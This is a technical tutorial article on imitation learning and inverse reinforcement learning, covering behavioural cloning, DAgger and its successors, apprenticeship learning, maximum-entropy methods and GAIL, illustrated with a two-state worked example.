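# Learning from demonstrations without per-state expert labels, and the limits of inverse reinforcement learning

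## What a demonstration records and what a per-state label adds

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to do a task from records of another agent doing it. That agent, the demonstrator, may be a person, a planning algorithm or a larger neural network. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but most of the theory doesn't require it to be skilled, because the aim is to match its performance. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to program, or when nobody can write a good formula for scoring it.

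Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count the driving system ALVINN, built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, among the field's earliest successes. Its neural network, with only five hidden units, learned to map a 30-by-32-pixel camera image to a driving action, and it drove a vehicle across North America.

A *per-state label* is the action the demonstrator took in a recorded situation. When every situation has one, learning is much like ordinary prediction. Plenty of recorded behaviour has no such labels. A video of someone cooking shows positions but no muscle commands, a database may record only whether each attempt succeeded, and a traffic census counts cars at junctions without tracking individual cars. Programs can still learn from some of these records. Others fit several policies or several aims equally well, and collecting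 more data of the same kind doesn't show which is right.

### A world with two states

A world with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, *stay* and *move*, can illustrate the basic terms. A *state* describes the present situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state for every state and action. Here both actions always succeed, so moving from state 1 always leads to state 2. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator's policy is to move with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, so it tends to leave state 1 and remain in state 2.

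One run of the task produces a *trajectory*, such as state 1, move; state 2, stay; state 2, stay; state 2, move; state 1, move. The number of steps in a run is the *horizon*, H. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, or to each state alone, and the *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards. The demonstrator's records contain no rewards, so suppose for illustration that each step in state 2 is worth 1 and each step in state 1 is worth 0. When runs have no fixed end, theorists keep the total finite by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where the *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's expected discounted total is 8.2 from state 2 and 7.2 from state 1.

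This demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 2 with the same probability, so its next state is state 2 with probability 0.8 wherever it is. After the first step, it therefore spends 20% of its time in state 1 and 80% in state 2. It spends 4% of its steps staying in state 1, 16% moving from state 1 to state 2, 64% staying in state 2 and 16% moving from state 2 to state 1. These shares are the policy's *occupancy*. Dividing the 16% of steps that leave state 1 by the 20% spent there gives the 0.8 probability of moving. The occupancy of states and actions together therefore determines the policy in every state the demonstrator visits, but the occupancy of states alone does not.

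### Copying the actions

*Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning on the recorded state-action pairs. The learner picks the candidate policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. In practice it minimises the *log loss*, which is the sum, over all recorded steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the action taken.

Suppose a demonstration log contains 20 visits to state 1, and the demonstrator moved on 16 of them and stayed on the other four. A candidate that moves there with probability 0.8 has a log loss of 10.0 on those visits, and one that moves with probability 0.5 has a log loss of 13.9. A candidate that always moves has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to staying. Counting wrong predictions instead would favour the candidate that always moves, which makes four errors in 20, and the learner would not reproduce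 the randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour.

A cloned policy is reliable in states like those in the log. During a run, however, the learner's own actions determine which states come next, and one wrong action can lead to a state that the demonstrator never entered. In the two-state world, suppose a stricter demonstrator always moves in state 1 and always stays in state 2, and every run starts in state 2. The log then contains only "state 2, stay". Suppose also that the learner moves by mistake once in 1,000 steps, and that it happens to stay in state 1, where it has no data. Each mistake then adds to the loss on every remaining step, and the expected loss over 100 steps is nearly 5. If the learner moved back immediately, each mistake would add to the loss on only one step, and the expected loss would be about 0.1.

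Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the general form of this problem, called *compounding error*. A policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states can accumulate an extra cost of up to H²ε over a run of H steps, and on some tasks the extra cost does grow with H². The same analysis applies to language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case error that grows with the square of the text's length for a small model trained only on a larger model's writing.

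### Asking for labels where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. As in cloning, the demonstrator first performs the task and the learner fits a policy to the log. The learner then runs its own policy, and the demonstrator labels each state the learner visits with the action the demonstrator would have taken. The learner adds these labels to the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole set. After several rounds, the policy that does best on validation runs is kept. Optionally, the demonstrator can take some of the actions in early rounds, because the first policies are poor and visit states that will not matter later. In the two-state world, the learner's first slip into state 1 produces the label "move", which solves the problem.

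How much this helps depends on μ (mu), as later papers write it, which is the most return that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With DAgger, the return lost relative to the demonstrator falls from the order of H²ε to the order of μHε, plus a constant, where ε is now the error on states that the learner itself visits. In the two-state world, μ is 1. If a wrong action sends a car over a cliff, μ can be as large as the whole return, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

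The experiments in the same paper show why more demonstrations alone may not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space, with a person providing the labels. The cloned controller fell off at the same rate however many laps the person drove, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned controller never learned to get free when pressed against one. DAgger's best controller travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The gain on handwriting recognition was small, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters,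 which fits the explanation because an earlier mistake in that task affects later inputs only through the previous letter.

### What the labels are worth

For more than a decade the contrast between H² and H served as the standard argument for interactive labelling. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the contrast came from the analysis. Let R be the largest possible return, B the number of candidate policies and N the number of recorded trajectories. For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the candidates, the older analysis of cloning bounded the loss in return by about RH log B / N. With the log loss, the bound is about

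R log B / N,

and the factor H has gone.

The proof uses the probability that learner and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trajectory. Up to the first disagreement the two behave identically, so this probability is the same whether the learner or the demonstrator is in control, and the shift from one set of states to the other adds no further loss. The loss on a trajectory with a disagreement is at most R. When Foster and colleagues varied the horizon in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the normalised loss of the cloned policies did not grow with it.

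This result depends on two conditions. First, the policy must use the same rule at every time step. With a separate rule for each step, log B grows with H, the quadratic dependence returns, and DAgger regains its advantage. Practical systems nearly always meet this condition because they use one network for all steps. Second, the demonstrator must be deterministic. The one in the running example is random, and for random demonstrators the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The leading term is then about √(σ² log B / N), where σ² is the variance in return caused by the demonstrator's own random choices, summed over the steps of a run. In the two-state world, each choice shifts the return by 1 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which contributes 0.16 per step. Over 100 steps, σ² is about 16, compared with a worst case of R² = 10,000.

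Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on the deterministic result in general. Their counterexample has two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a recovery cost of 1. In this example, every learner, even one that can query the demonstrator, loses at least on the order of H/N.

A learner can match a discrete action exactly but can only approximate a continuous one, such as a motor torque. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control systems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator's execution error exceeds its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the systems damp out small disturbances by themselves. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, and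 so can plain cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. If the system is unstable, no method that relies on recorded trajectories alone can avoid it. These are worst cases, and the walking task above, which has continuous actions, showed no such growth.

The result of Foster and colleagues counts trajectories, and an interactive trajectory needs H separate answers from the demonstrator. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner runs its current policy, draws one state at random from the run, asks for the demonstrator's action in that state alone, and updates at once. After N labelled states the loss is at most about

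μH log B / N.

Suppose one queried label costs C times as much as one logged state-action pair, where C ≥ 1. The budget for N queries then covers CN/H recorded trajectories, for which the cloning bound is RH log B / (CN). Querying has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

In the two-state world with the strict demonstrator and 100 steps, R is 100 and μ is 1, so a query may cost many times as much as a logged pair and still be the better choice. There are four deterministic policies, and log 4 is about 1.39. Leaving out constants and confidence terms, guaranteeing a loss of at most one step takes either 139 recorded runs, which contain 13,900 logged pairs, or 139 queried labels. Both figures are pessimistic for such a simple world, where a single label for state 1 would be enough. At a cliff edge, where μ is close to R, the condition fails and the learner should use recordings.

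Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, each with episodes of 1,000 steps. The demonstrators were deterministic networks already trained by reinforcement learning, and the learners had the same architecture. Over ten runs per method, with each query counted the same as a logged pair, STAGGER did better than cloning and its results varied less. With half as many labels, it matched or beat cloning on several of the tasks. The gains were clearest on the harder tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and smaller on Ant and Hopper.

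A variant that asked for labels along whole runs did worse than STAGGER and in many cases worse than cloning. Early policies reach useless states, and the demonstrator had to label those runs to the end. So the advantage comes from asking about single states, and interaction alone does not guarantee it. The theory covers discrete actions, but the four tasks have continuous ones, so the experiments support the claim without quite testing the theorem. Li and Zhang also ignore the burden of the learner's own practice runs, which is negligible in a simulator but seldom on a road.

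Recordings and queries can complement each other. Li and Zhang describe a world in which the demonstrator drives along a cliff edge and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. A mistake on the edge is fatal, while a mistake on the slope leads to a rest area that the demonstrator never enters. A cloned policy gets stuck in the rest area because it has no label there. A learner that starts with queries alone keeps going over the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. Recordings that cover the edge, plus a few queries for the rest area, are enough to match the demonstrator at far lower annotation cost. On the MuJoCo tasks, where a query cost twice as much as a logged pair, a suitable mix of recordings and queries did better than either alone.

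The price C depends mostly on who the demonstrator is. Labelling takes more work when a person must judge an unfamiliar situation than when a program can do it, which helps to explain why language modelling uses the idea. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a method inspired by DAgger, a large model grades the tokens that a smaller model produces. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a system that answers a question by looking up one passage after another. Its labels take no extra work because the known set of correct passages supplies the right next step from any point, including points reached by mistake.

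All the guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, but a small network imitating a large one may be unable to represent that policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, showed that queries also help in that case. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the demonstrator for actions in states the learner visits. It needs only a class of functions that contains the demonstrator's *value function*, the expected remaining return after each action, and does not fit the action probabilities. They proved that this weaker requirement is enough with queries but, without further assumptions, is not enough to learn efficiently from recordings alone. In four standard control tasks with a demonstrator network 64 units wide, cloning and DAgger did well when the learner had the same width and got worse as the learner shrank. OVI still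 did well at the smallest width, two units.

### Poorer records, and two different goals

Most records of behaviour contain less than a full demonstration. The table shows what each kind of record would contain for the original demonstrator, which moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

| Record | Content in the two-state world | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | State 1, move; state 2, stay; state 2, stay | Actions in states the demonstrator never visits |
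| Averages | 20% of steps in state 1, 80% in state 2 | The order of events and the action in each state |
| States only | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | The actions |
| One score per run | 80 of 100 steps in state 2 | Which steps and actions earned the score |
| Population counts | Of 1,000 agents, about 200 in state 1 at each step | Which agents moved |

How much the gap matters depends on both the world and the record. Losing the actions does no harm in this world because both actions always succeed, so a change of state means "move" and a repeated state means "stay". If moves sometimes failed, a repeated state could mean either. Keeping only the averages does more harm, because a demonstrator that moved half as often, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, would also spend 20% of its time in state 1. No number of such averages would distinguish the two demonstrators.

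Whether a gap matters also depends on the goal, since a learner can perform as well as the demonstrator without copying it exactly. Viano and colleagues ran OVI in a small artificial world with many equally good policies. The learner's return approached the demonstrator's, but the distance between their trajectories did not shrink because the learner chose different actions of equal value. DAgger, which tries to match the demonstrator's actions, came closer to the demonstrator's trajectories but took longer to reach the same return.

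The other goal is to know the demonstrator's reward function, which *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer from behaviour. Knowing the reward is useful when circumstances change. Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a cost function for foot placement from demonstrations. The robot could then plan its steps on terrain the demonstrations had not covered, where a table of copied actions would have been little use. But a learner can imitate well without having found the reward, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, making state 2 worth 2 instead of 1 does not change the best policy.

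Knowing the reward does not guarantee good imitation either. Viano and colleagues built a family of two-step tasks in which the learner has the exact reward function from the start and may query the demonstrator while it learns. The number of rounds it needs still grows in proportion to the number of states, because the learner can tell from the reward which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

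## Matching average behaviour instead of individual actions

A learner with no record of individual actions can still do as well as the demonstrator if it reproduces the right averages. Suppose a taxi company knows only the average number of motorway miles, side-street miles and left turns per trip for its drivers. It can look for a routing policy with the same averages. If the drivers care about nothing else, that policy is as good as theirs, even where it takes different roads. These methods grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, and most compute a reward function in the process, but it may differ from the demonstrator's.

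### Fitting a reward to a complete policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from a much richer record. In their simplest case the learner knows the demonstrator's action in every state, along with the dynamics and the discount factor, and looks for a reward that makes all those actions optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition out. Let R list one reward per state. For every state and every alternative action a,

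(p* − pₐ) (I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where p* holds the next-state probabilities under the demonstrator's action, pₐ holds those under the alternative, and P* stacks the p* of all states into a matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹ R is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. The inequality therefore requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as the alternative's.

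A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a way to choose among the rewards that pass. Their linear programme sums the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the best alternative over all states, subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and maximises the result with a cap on the size of each reward.

In the two-state world, the strict demonstrator always moves in state 1 and always stays in state 2, so the condition reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. With a cap of 1, the programme returns rewards of −1 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 if λ is below 2, and zero for both if λ is above 2. Rewards of 0 and 1 fit the behaviour equally well. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore determines only the order of the rewards, and their values come from the cap and the penalty.

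### Apprenticeship learning

The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) needs no action labels, but it gives up on recovering the true reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known *features* of the state, each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might indicate a collision and another that the car is in the right-hand lane. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is w·φ(s). The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

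The *feature expectations* of a policy π are its average discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy π is w·μ(π). To estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, the learner sums the discounted features along each recorded sequence of states and averages over the runs. This calculation doesn't use the demonstrator's actions, but the learner needs the dynamics, or a simulator, to compute the feature expectations of its own policies.

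The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
3. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise, take w·φ(s) as the reward and compute the optimal policy for it.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

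Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner. Later methods with learned critics develop this idea.

When the loop stops, the learner can mix the policies it has collected by choosing one at random at the start of each run and keeping to it. The feature expectations of a mixture are the weighted average of its members', and some mixture lies within ε of μ_E. The guarantee on its return takes one line. For the demonstrator's unknown weights w*,

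|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε.

The first inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz, since the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w* is at most the sum of its absolute weights, which is at most 1. Since the bound holds for every permitted w*, the learner can match the demonstrator's return without identifying the demonstrator's reward weights.

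In the two-state world, the algorithm can match the demonstrator's average behaviour without reproducing its individual actions. Suppose the only feature is 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, γ is 0.9, and every run starts in state 2. The original demonstrator's feature expectation equals its discounted return, 8.2. If the learner begins with a policy that picks actions at random, its total is 5.5. The best weight in step 2 is 1, with a margin of 2.7, and the optimal policy for that reward stays in state 2 for a total of 10. On the next pass, the new policy scores higher than the demonstrator under any positive weight, and the random policy does under any negative weight. The best margin is therefore zero, at a weight of zero, and the loop stops. Following the second policy on 60% of runs and the random policy on the other 40% gives an average return of exactly 8.2, but no single run looks like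 the demonstrator's. The last reward the algorithm computed is zero everywhere.

Tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose a policy is unnecessary. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace any such mixture with one ordinary policy. Their method averages the occupancies of the mixture's members, then divides the occupancy of each state-action pair by that of its state to get the probability of the action. In this example, the resulting policy moves with probability 0.5 in state 1 and about 0.13 in state 2. Its total is again 8.2, but it still differs from the demonstrator's policy.

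Abbeel and Ng also bounded the amount of data. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

runs. The number depends on how many features there are and not on how many states. It is also pessimistic: with one feature, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence, it comes to 738 runs of the two-state world.

One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature per region, in which 30% of actions failed and caused a random move. The learner came close to the demonstrator's return after a few recorded runs, far fewer than the methods that copied actions needed. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. When the driver tried to hit other cars, collisions took up 11.7% of the driver's time and 13.3% of the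 learned controller's. Lane use matched less closely, with the driver in the middle lane 47% of the time and the controller 32%. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so the only test was whether the driving looked right. The researchers had also picked each controller by inspection from those the algorithm produced.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies and mixtures share the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns whichever ones its search happens to reach. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the highest *entropy*, a standard measure of unpredictability, among all those that match the demonstrated feature totals. Any other choice would favour some paths over others in ways that the totals don't justify.

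Suppose first that the dynamics are deterministic, as on a road network. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ, and f̃ the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

Attach a multiplier to each constraint: a list θ for the features and a number η for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0, and therefore

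P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. The multipliers now play the part of reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times (about 2.7 times) as likely.

The learner still has to find θ. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

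the demonstrated feature totals minus the predicted ones. If the demonstrator drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. The function has a single peak, where the two sets of totals agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the result.

Each step of this climb requires solving a planning problem, because the predicted feature totals depend on what an agent with the current weights would do. Listing every path is impractical, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end of the run. For each state, they add up the exponentiated total rewards of all the ways to continue, and an action's probability is its share of that sum. A forward pass then carries the starting probabilities through the network to give the expected number of visits to each state, from which the predicted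 feature totals follow.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The model was given the start and destination of 7,403 trips kept out of training, and its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and two other inverse reinforcement learning methods reached 75.3% and 77.7%. These margins are modest, but the maximum-entropy model also gives a probability for every route, which the fastest-route model cannot.

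### What the principle adds to the data

Suppose we know only that a demonstrator in the two-state world spends 80% of its time in state 2 in the long run. Let p be its probability of moving when in state 1 and q its probability of moving when in state 2. In the long run it must enter and leave each state equally often, so 0.2p = 0.8q, or p = 4q. Every pair of probabilities with this ratio matches the 80% figure exactly.

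Both actions always succeed, so all the unpredictability of a path comes from the choice of actions. The entropy per step is the entropy of the choice in each state, weighted by the time spent there:

0.2 h(p) + 0.8 h(q), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Substituting p = 4q and setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)(1 − q) = pq, which simplifies to p + q = 1. Since p = 4q, the only solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0.2.

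| Move in state 1 | Move in state 2 | Time in state 2 | Entropy per step | Steps that are moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.39 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.50 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.45 | 40% |

Under 0.8 and 0.2, successive states are independent, and any dependence between them would make the path easier to predict.

The gradient method gives the same result. In this world, if state 2 has weight θ, the next state is state 2 with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ). At θ = 0, the model predicts a share of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a step size of 4, the first update raises the weight to 1.2 and the predicted share to 0.77. The second raises them to 1.33 and 0.79. The weight converges to log 4, about 1.39, where the predicted share is 0.8.

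The method gives the right answer for the original demonstrator. The more sluggish one, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, has the same record, so the method gives the same answer, which is wrong in this case. Only the principle determines which of the two the method chooses.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) offers a serious argument for making that choice anyway. It proves that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss of any prediction when the truth may be anything that fits the feature totals. In the two-state world, predicting 0.8 and 0.2 gives a log loss of 0.50 per step whichever of the fitting demonstrators is the real one. Predicting 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.39 if that is correct and 0.60 if the demonstrator really moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Maximum entropy is therefore a sensible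 way for a forecaster to limit the worst-case loss, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about what the demonstrator does or wants. The difficulty grows when a record summarises the paths of many agents whom nobody tracked individually.

### When chance affects the outcome

The path formula needs a correction when actions can have random results. The 2008 paper multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random outcomes, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when this effect is large, maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain outcomes. This happens because the entropy of a path includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the agent's choices.

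In a simple example, an agent chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a gamble, which gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5. The path formula gives the safe action a weight of e¹, or about 2.7, and the gamble a weight of 0.1e⁵ + 0.9, or about 15.7, so it predicts that the agent will gamble 85% of the time. It assigns 80% of its probability to the path where the agent gambles and wins, as though the agent could control whether it wins.

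Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced the entropy of the path with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts:

H = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

To maximise H while matching the demonstrated feature totals, add to it θ times the difference between the learner's totals and the demonstrator's. For a fixed θ the demonstrator's totals are constant. What remains is an ordinary planning problem, with a reward of θ·φ(s,a) and a bonus for randomness. At the last step, the policy that maximises the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q is the action's reward. Carrying the resulting value back one step at a time gives

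Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

This is value iteration, the standard method for computing an optimal policy, with a softened maximum. It averages over chance outcomes through E[V(s′)], so the gamble is valued at 0.5, and the predicted probability of choosing it falls from 85% to 38%. The gradient is still the demonstrated totals minus the predicted totals. When the dynamics are deterministic, the two methods give the same result, so the calculation for the two-state world still holds.

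An agent that follows these equations is *entropy-regularised*, meaning that better actions are more probable but none has probability zero. Assuming that the demonstrator is such an agent lets the method treat imperfections in the demonstrations as noise. In a simulated helicopter test, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five noisy attempts at hovering. A method that assumed optimal demonstrations learned a poor controller from them, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The causal-entropy method recovered a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

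Transport economists had a closely related model of route choice, called recursive logit. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that it uses the same recursion under stated assumptions. They also warn that reproducing observed routes does not mean recovering travellers' preferences, and that a reward that fits present behaviour may not predict the response to a toll or a road closure. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even complete knowledge of an entropy-regularised agent's policy leaves one free number per state in its reward.

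### Where feature matching fails

The guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. If the true reward differs from such a sum by at most e in every state, the difference can change a policy's return by up to e/(1 − γ). The learner can then fall short of the demonstrator by up to a further 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20e when γ is 0.9. Abbeel and Ng call this decline graceful, which is accurate if e is small.

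Suppose the sluggish demonstrator in the two-state world rarely moves because moving is tiring. If maximum entropy matches only the time in state 2, it returns a policy that moves twice as often and so takes twice the effort. The inferred reward is also wrong. Matching the share of steps that are moves, 16%, as well would recover the demonstrator's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 exactly, with a weight of 0.41 on state 2 and −1.30 on moving. Without that feature, the weight on state 2 is 1.39, which wrongly attributes the demonstrator's reluctance to move to a strong preference for state 2.

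The obvious remedy is to add features. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, any reward is linear in the features, and the feature expectations are the full state-action occupancy, which determines the policy in every state the demonstrator visits. But the learner then needs records of actions again, and it needs more data as the number of features grows. Levine, Popović and Koltun instead built features automatically in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's in simulated highway driving.

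Matching averages can fail when the reward is nonlinear, even if the learner measures the right quantity. A car that always travels at 60 km/h has the same average speed as one that splits its time equally between 30 and 90, but a passenger whose discomfort grows with the square of the departure from 60 will prefer the first. Adding the square of the speed as a second feature solves this case. When nobody knows the right form, the learner can use a flexible function such as a neural network. Gleave and Toyer show that the method still works as a search for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, with the gradient of the reward function in place of the features. The argument from maximum entropy and matched totals no longer applies, although they report that the method seems to work well in practice. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* treats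 the reward as a smooth unknown function of the features and estimates it from a limited set of feature values.

The computation needed for planning is a more practical obstacle. Every change to the weights requires solving the planning problem again, and a single sweep of value iteration can take a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a world the size of Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 16,384 states and four actions, that is about a billion operations per sweep if any state can follow any other. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists this disproportionate growth among the field's main challenges. Route choice requires still more computation because each destination is a separate planning problem.

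Syed and colleagues removed the loop for problems of moderate size. Their linear programme treats the occupancies as the unknowns. It requires the flow into each state to equal the flow out, with allowance for starting states and discounting, and maximises the smallest margin by which the learner's feature totals exceed the demonstrator's. On grid worlds it ran up to 100 times as fast as an earlier iterative algorithm. The method assumes that every feature is desirable, which lets the learner improve on a mediocre demonstrator. In the two-state world, the learner would stay in state 2 and collect 10 instead of 8.2. The programme still needs the dynamics and one unknown for every state-action pair, which rules it out for a robot with continuous joint angles or a camera as its sensor.

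## Learning by telling the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's

Feature matching fails when the chosen features leave out something the demonstrator cares about, such as the effort of moving. *Adversarial imitation learning* replaces the features with a *critic*, a neural network that learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's. The learner uses the critic's output as its reward and adjusts its behaviour until the critic can do no better than guess. The demonstrator doesn't have to label the new states that the learner reaches. Most versions need recordings of the demonstrator's actions, but *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) compares only pairs of successive states.

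### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the approach in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), usually shortened to GAIL. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

The derivation starts from inverse reinforcement learning with a cost c, the negative of a reward. Let ρ_π be the learner's occupancy of state-action pairs and ρ_E the demonstrator's, so that c·ρ_π is the learner's expected total cost. The aim is a cost under which the demonstrator beats every other policy by the widest margin:

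max over c of { min over π of [c·ρ_π − H(π)] − c·ρ_E − ψ(c) }.

Here H is the causal entropy and ψ is a penalty that makes some cost functions less eligible than others. If c may be any function, reversing the order of the maximum and the minimum leaves the resulting policy unchanged. Finding the cost and then the best policy for it becomes a single problem:

min over π of { ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π) }, where ψ*(x) = max over c of { c·x − ψ(c) }.

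The choice of penalty therefore determines how the method measures the distance between the two occupancies. With no penalty, any difference counts as infinitely large, so the learner must match the recorded occupancy exactly. Ho and Ermon rejected this option because a finite set of recordings misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, and the learner would have to avoid all those missing pairs. A penalty that allows only weighted sums of chosen features gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy bonus. That method scales to large environments but depends on well-chosen features.

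GAIL uses a penalty that turns the distance into a classification problem. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes it as

max over D of { E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] },

where D(s,a) is the critic's probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and the two averages run over the demonstrator's steps and the learner's. For a fixed policy, setting the derivative to zero gives the best critic, D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Putting this back into the formula gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancies, minus a constant. This divergence is zero only when the two are identical, and it never exceeds log 2. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) accordingly describes GAIL as minimising the divergence minus a multiple of the entropy.

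Training repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the critic to raise D on the demonstrator's steps and lower it on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's steps a reward of −log(1 − D).
4. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to collect more of this reward, plus the entropy bonus.

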